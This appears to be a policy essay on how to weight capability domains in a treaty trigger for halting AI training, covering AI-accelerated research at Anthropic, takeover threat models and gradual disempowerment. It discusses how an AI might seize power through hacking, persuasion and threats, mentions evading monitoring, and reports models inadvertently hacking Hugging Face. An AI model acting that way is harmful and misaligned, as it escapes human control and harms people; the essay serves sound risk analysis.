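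The dispute over such a small margin shows how much the result depends on who measures it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. If a treaty set its threshold at exactly two, whether AI had crossed it would depend on differences smaller than the error in any of these estimates.

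METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a good early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low.

None of the three weightings would have picked up this acceleration by counting passes. Wage weighting is the worst, because computer research scientists earn about 0.06% of American wages. Risk weighting gives AI research 30% in the example, but even that adds nothing until AI matches human researchers. Epoch AI's tests suggest that public models had not done so by November. Their research plans and experiments still needed a person to correct them, even though progress at Anthropic had apparently doubled.

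Research can speed up this much before AI passes the domain because much of the work is routine. The Decoder summarises Anthropic's argument that major new ideas in AI come years apart, while most progress between them is incremental work that its models already do well. Even if AI never develops good judgement about what to study, each engineer gets far more done. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the chance that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. A trigger for this danger should therefore measure the speed of research directly, as Anthropic's threshold tries to do, rather than whether AI has replaced the researchers.

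How much the researchers themselves have sped up is harder to say. Cotra treats overall progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms alone account for a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. She then uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of progress in algorithms = (labour)^½ × (computing power)^½

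If computing power stays the same, the speed of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Her range of two to three times as fast therefore implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because each new idea is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic staff informally estimate twelve.

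METR (2026) used the same type of model, starting from an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's engineers write. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^½, or about 2.8 times. The true gain could be higher, because this assumes that AI helps only with coding. It could also be lower, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that eight times as many lines is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Estimates from under three to twelve are too far apart to serve as a trigger. The pace of capability growth is easier to measure.

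The parties might also have less time than they expected. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. These are projections from a short run of data, and a shortage of computing power or new ideas could break the trend.

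Inspectors would need to see inside the companies to use such a trigger. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion. A treaty whose members are rivals would face that problem with every company.

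### AI systems that take power

Taking power against human wishes would probably require several abilities together, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy. Risk weighting tracks this danger best. In the example, it starts a halt once AI has passed AI research and cybersecurity, at 55%, while the system is still worse than people at persuasion and strategy. Under equal weighting, a system that has also passed persuasion and strategy scores exactly 50%, and training continues until it passes one more domain. Under wage weighting, that system scores 27%, and a halt would not begin until it had also passed either office work or teaching and service, though it might need neither to take power.

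But none of these scores measures whether an AI system would *try* to take power. A capable system that reliably obeyed people would score the same as one working against them, so risk weighting can also trigger a halt when this danger is absent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. The incident was nothing like a seizure of power, but it was more informative about whether people can control these systems than any count of domains. No score would have changed that day, because the models had not passed anything new. Kaplan's proposal to track how well systems evade monitoring comes closer to measuring the danger.

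Supporters of wage weights can reply that an AI would struggle to keep power if it couldn't do ordinary work. An AI that destroyed or alienated humanity would still need power stations and chip factories, and a way to repair them. If it could do 70% of all paid work, it would need far fewer people, so the wage score may indicate how permanent a takeover would be. But a high wage score may come too late to warn of the takeover itself. Rulers don't need to do their subjects' jobs, and an AI that could threaten or persuade enough people might take control long before it could replace them.

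### People who lose income and influence

Wage weighting works best for a slower danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create, and that need weakens as AI takes over these roles. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its voters, and companies that sell mainly to other automated companies have less reason to care what people want. These changes reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could lobby for laws that favour automation, and governments that depend on those companies could pass them.

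If this is what the parties fear, wage weights are themselves a form of risk weights. Let Wᵢ be the wages in domain i, and suppose that the harm when AI replaces people there is k × Wᵢ, in proportion to the pay they lose. The domain's risk weight is its share of all the harm:

kWᵢ ÷ (kW₁ + kW₂ + … + kWₙ) = Wᵢ ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)

The constant k cancels, leaving the wage weight. It has to use wages from a base year, because a score based on current wages can fall as people lose their pay, which is the harm the parties want to prevent.

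Pay is an imperfect measure of influence, though. Police officers earn only about half a percent of all American wages, yet a government that wants to suppress a protest needs their cooperation, as well as that of soldiers, clerks and judges. Replacing all of them might do more to reduce a government's dependence on its citizens than replacing every office worker. Parties who share Kulveit and Douglas's concerns about the state would therefore weight these jobs well above their share of wages.

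The wage-weighted threshold was not met in 2026, and that seems to have been the right result. Epoch AI has automated part of one job that its test used to include, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time. Replacement would be expected to start this way, but the rest of the work still needed people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called the newer Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in November, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He noted that this leaves out most jobs, because computer use is only part of them.

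A threshold of "most work" might still come too late to prevent this danger. Suppose a halt begins when AI can do 51% of paid work. Even if no one trains another AI system, employers can keep replacing people with existing ones until about half of all wages are gone. To prevent that, the parties would need to limit how employers use AI, or protect people's income and political power in other ways, such as broad ownership of AI companies.

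In a reply to the 2025 paper, Greenblatt was sceptical of this kind of failure if developers could make each AI system do what its user intends without much extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to look after their interests, and those who owned shares or land would keep an income. He was more worried about people using AI to seize power for themselves. It is also somewhat reassuring that the right to vote spread in the United States during the same century in which most farm jobs disappeared.

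Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues anticipated much of this. They could answer that farm workers were able to move to factories and offices that needed them, while AI may compete with people in nearly every job at once. Owners depend on governments to protect their property, and a government that no longer needs its citizens may not protect it. The disagreement is largely about whether people would notice the change and act on it while they still had the power to do so.

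If the parties fear both a sudden catastrophe and a slow loss of influence, averaging the two sets of weights can produce a trigger that responds to neither. With half the weight from wages and half from risk, the three hypothetical systems from earlier score as follows.

| System | Wage score | Risk score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 15% | 80% | 47.5% |
| Office | 70% | 5% | 37.5% |
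| Strategist | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |

The laboratory system could help cause a pandemic, and the office system could replace most paid work, but neither would start a halt. If each danger had its own trigger, all three systems would start one.

### Is broad ability the better warning?

Some people think a broad economic measure gives better warning even of sudden catastrophes. They argue that people dominate other animals through general competence and cooperation, not through any particular dangerous skill, and that nobody can list every route to disaster in advance. The cryptographic discoveries, for example, came from mathematical ability. Most of the company and government lists compared earlier include hacking as a danger, but none includes mathematical ability. A broad measure would cover abilities whose dangers nobody has yet recognised.

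This reasoning supports equal weights at least as much as economic ones. Mathematics makes up 10% of the ten-domain score, while professional mathematicians earn a tiny fraction of all wages. A wage score covers many abilities in principle, but a few very large kinds of work determine most of it.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a stronger case for the economic view in 2025, when they were at Epoch AI. Soon afterwards they helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They argued that most of AI's value will come from automating labour across the economy, and that research matters less than people assume. By the official estimate they cite, private research spending has added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth since the late 1980s. They also argued that scientists do much more than reason. Scientists run equipment, coordinate with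 colleagues and keep long projects on track, so an AI that could fully replace them could probably do a large part of everyone else's work. On this view, AI would pass the threshold in research at about the same time as in many other domains, and a wage score would give nearly as much warning as a risk score.

The usual answer is that AI research is unlike other research because its product is better AI. A system good only at AI research could help build successors that were good at everything else. Suppose AI passes the six domains in the order listed earlier, beginning with AI research and software. The wage score rises from 10% to 12%, 15%, 30% and then 75%, so it passes 50% at the fifth domain. If AI passes one domain a year, the halt begins four years after AI passes the first. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, the halt begins less than five months after. Parties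 that waited for the wage score would have lost most of the time they needed.

METR's assessment bears on this argument but does not settle it. Progress at Anthropic sped up while AI was still far from doing most paid work, as people who worry about AI research would expect. But METR measured that progress mostly on well-defined tasks with clear answers, and Erdil and Barnett's side could reply that faster gains on benchmarks need not mean faster gains in the abilities that jobs require. Hong's results give them some support. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch AI's capabilities index, yet Astra scored 65% on the staff tasks and Fable 82%. But the best score in the October round was 65%, so performance on real work may be improving quickly too. If scores on tests like this one begin to rise twice as fast as they used to, it will be much harder to argue that the acceleration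 is confined to benchmarks.

The two views may also agree more if "economic value" means what better AI would add, instead of what people earn today. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to tests such as GDPval that choose their domains by share of GDP. They expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few areas where customers will pay for the most capable models, so their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate. Its eleven domains include cybersecurity, biology and AI that improves itself, all of which appear on the lists of catastrophic risks. Kan and colleagues chose these domains because they think frontier AI will be most valuable there, and for the same reason they included finance, law and quantitative trading, which would add little to the chance of a pandemic or a takeover.
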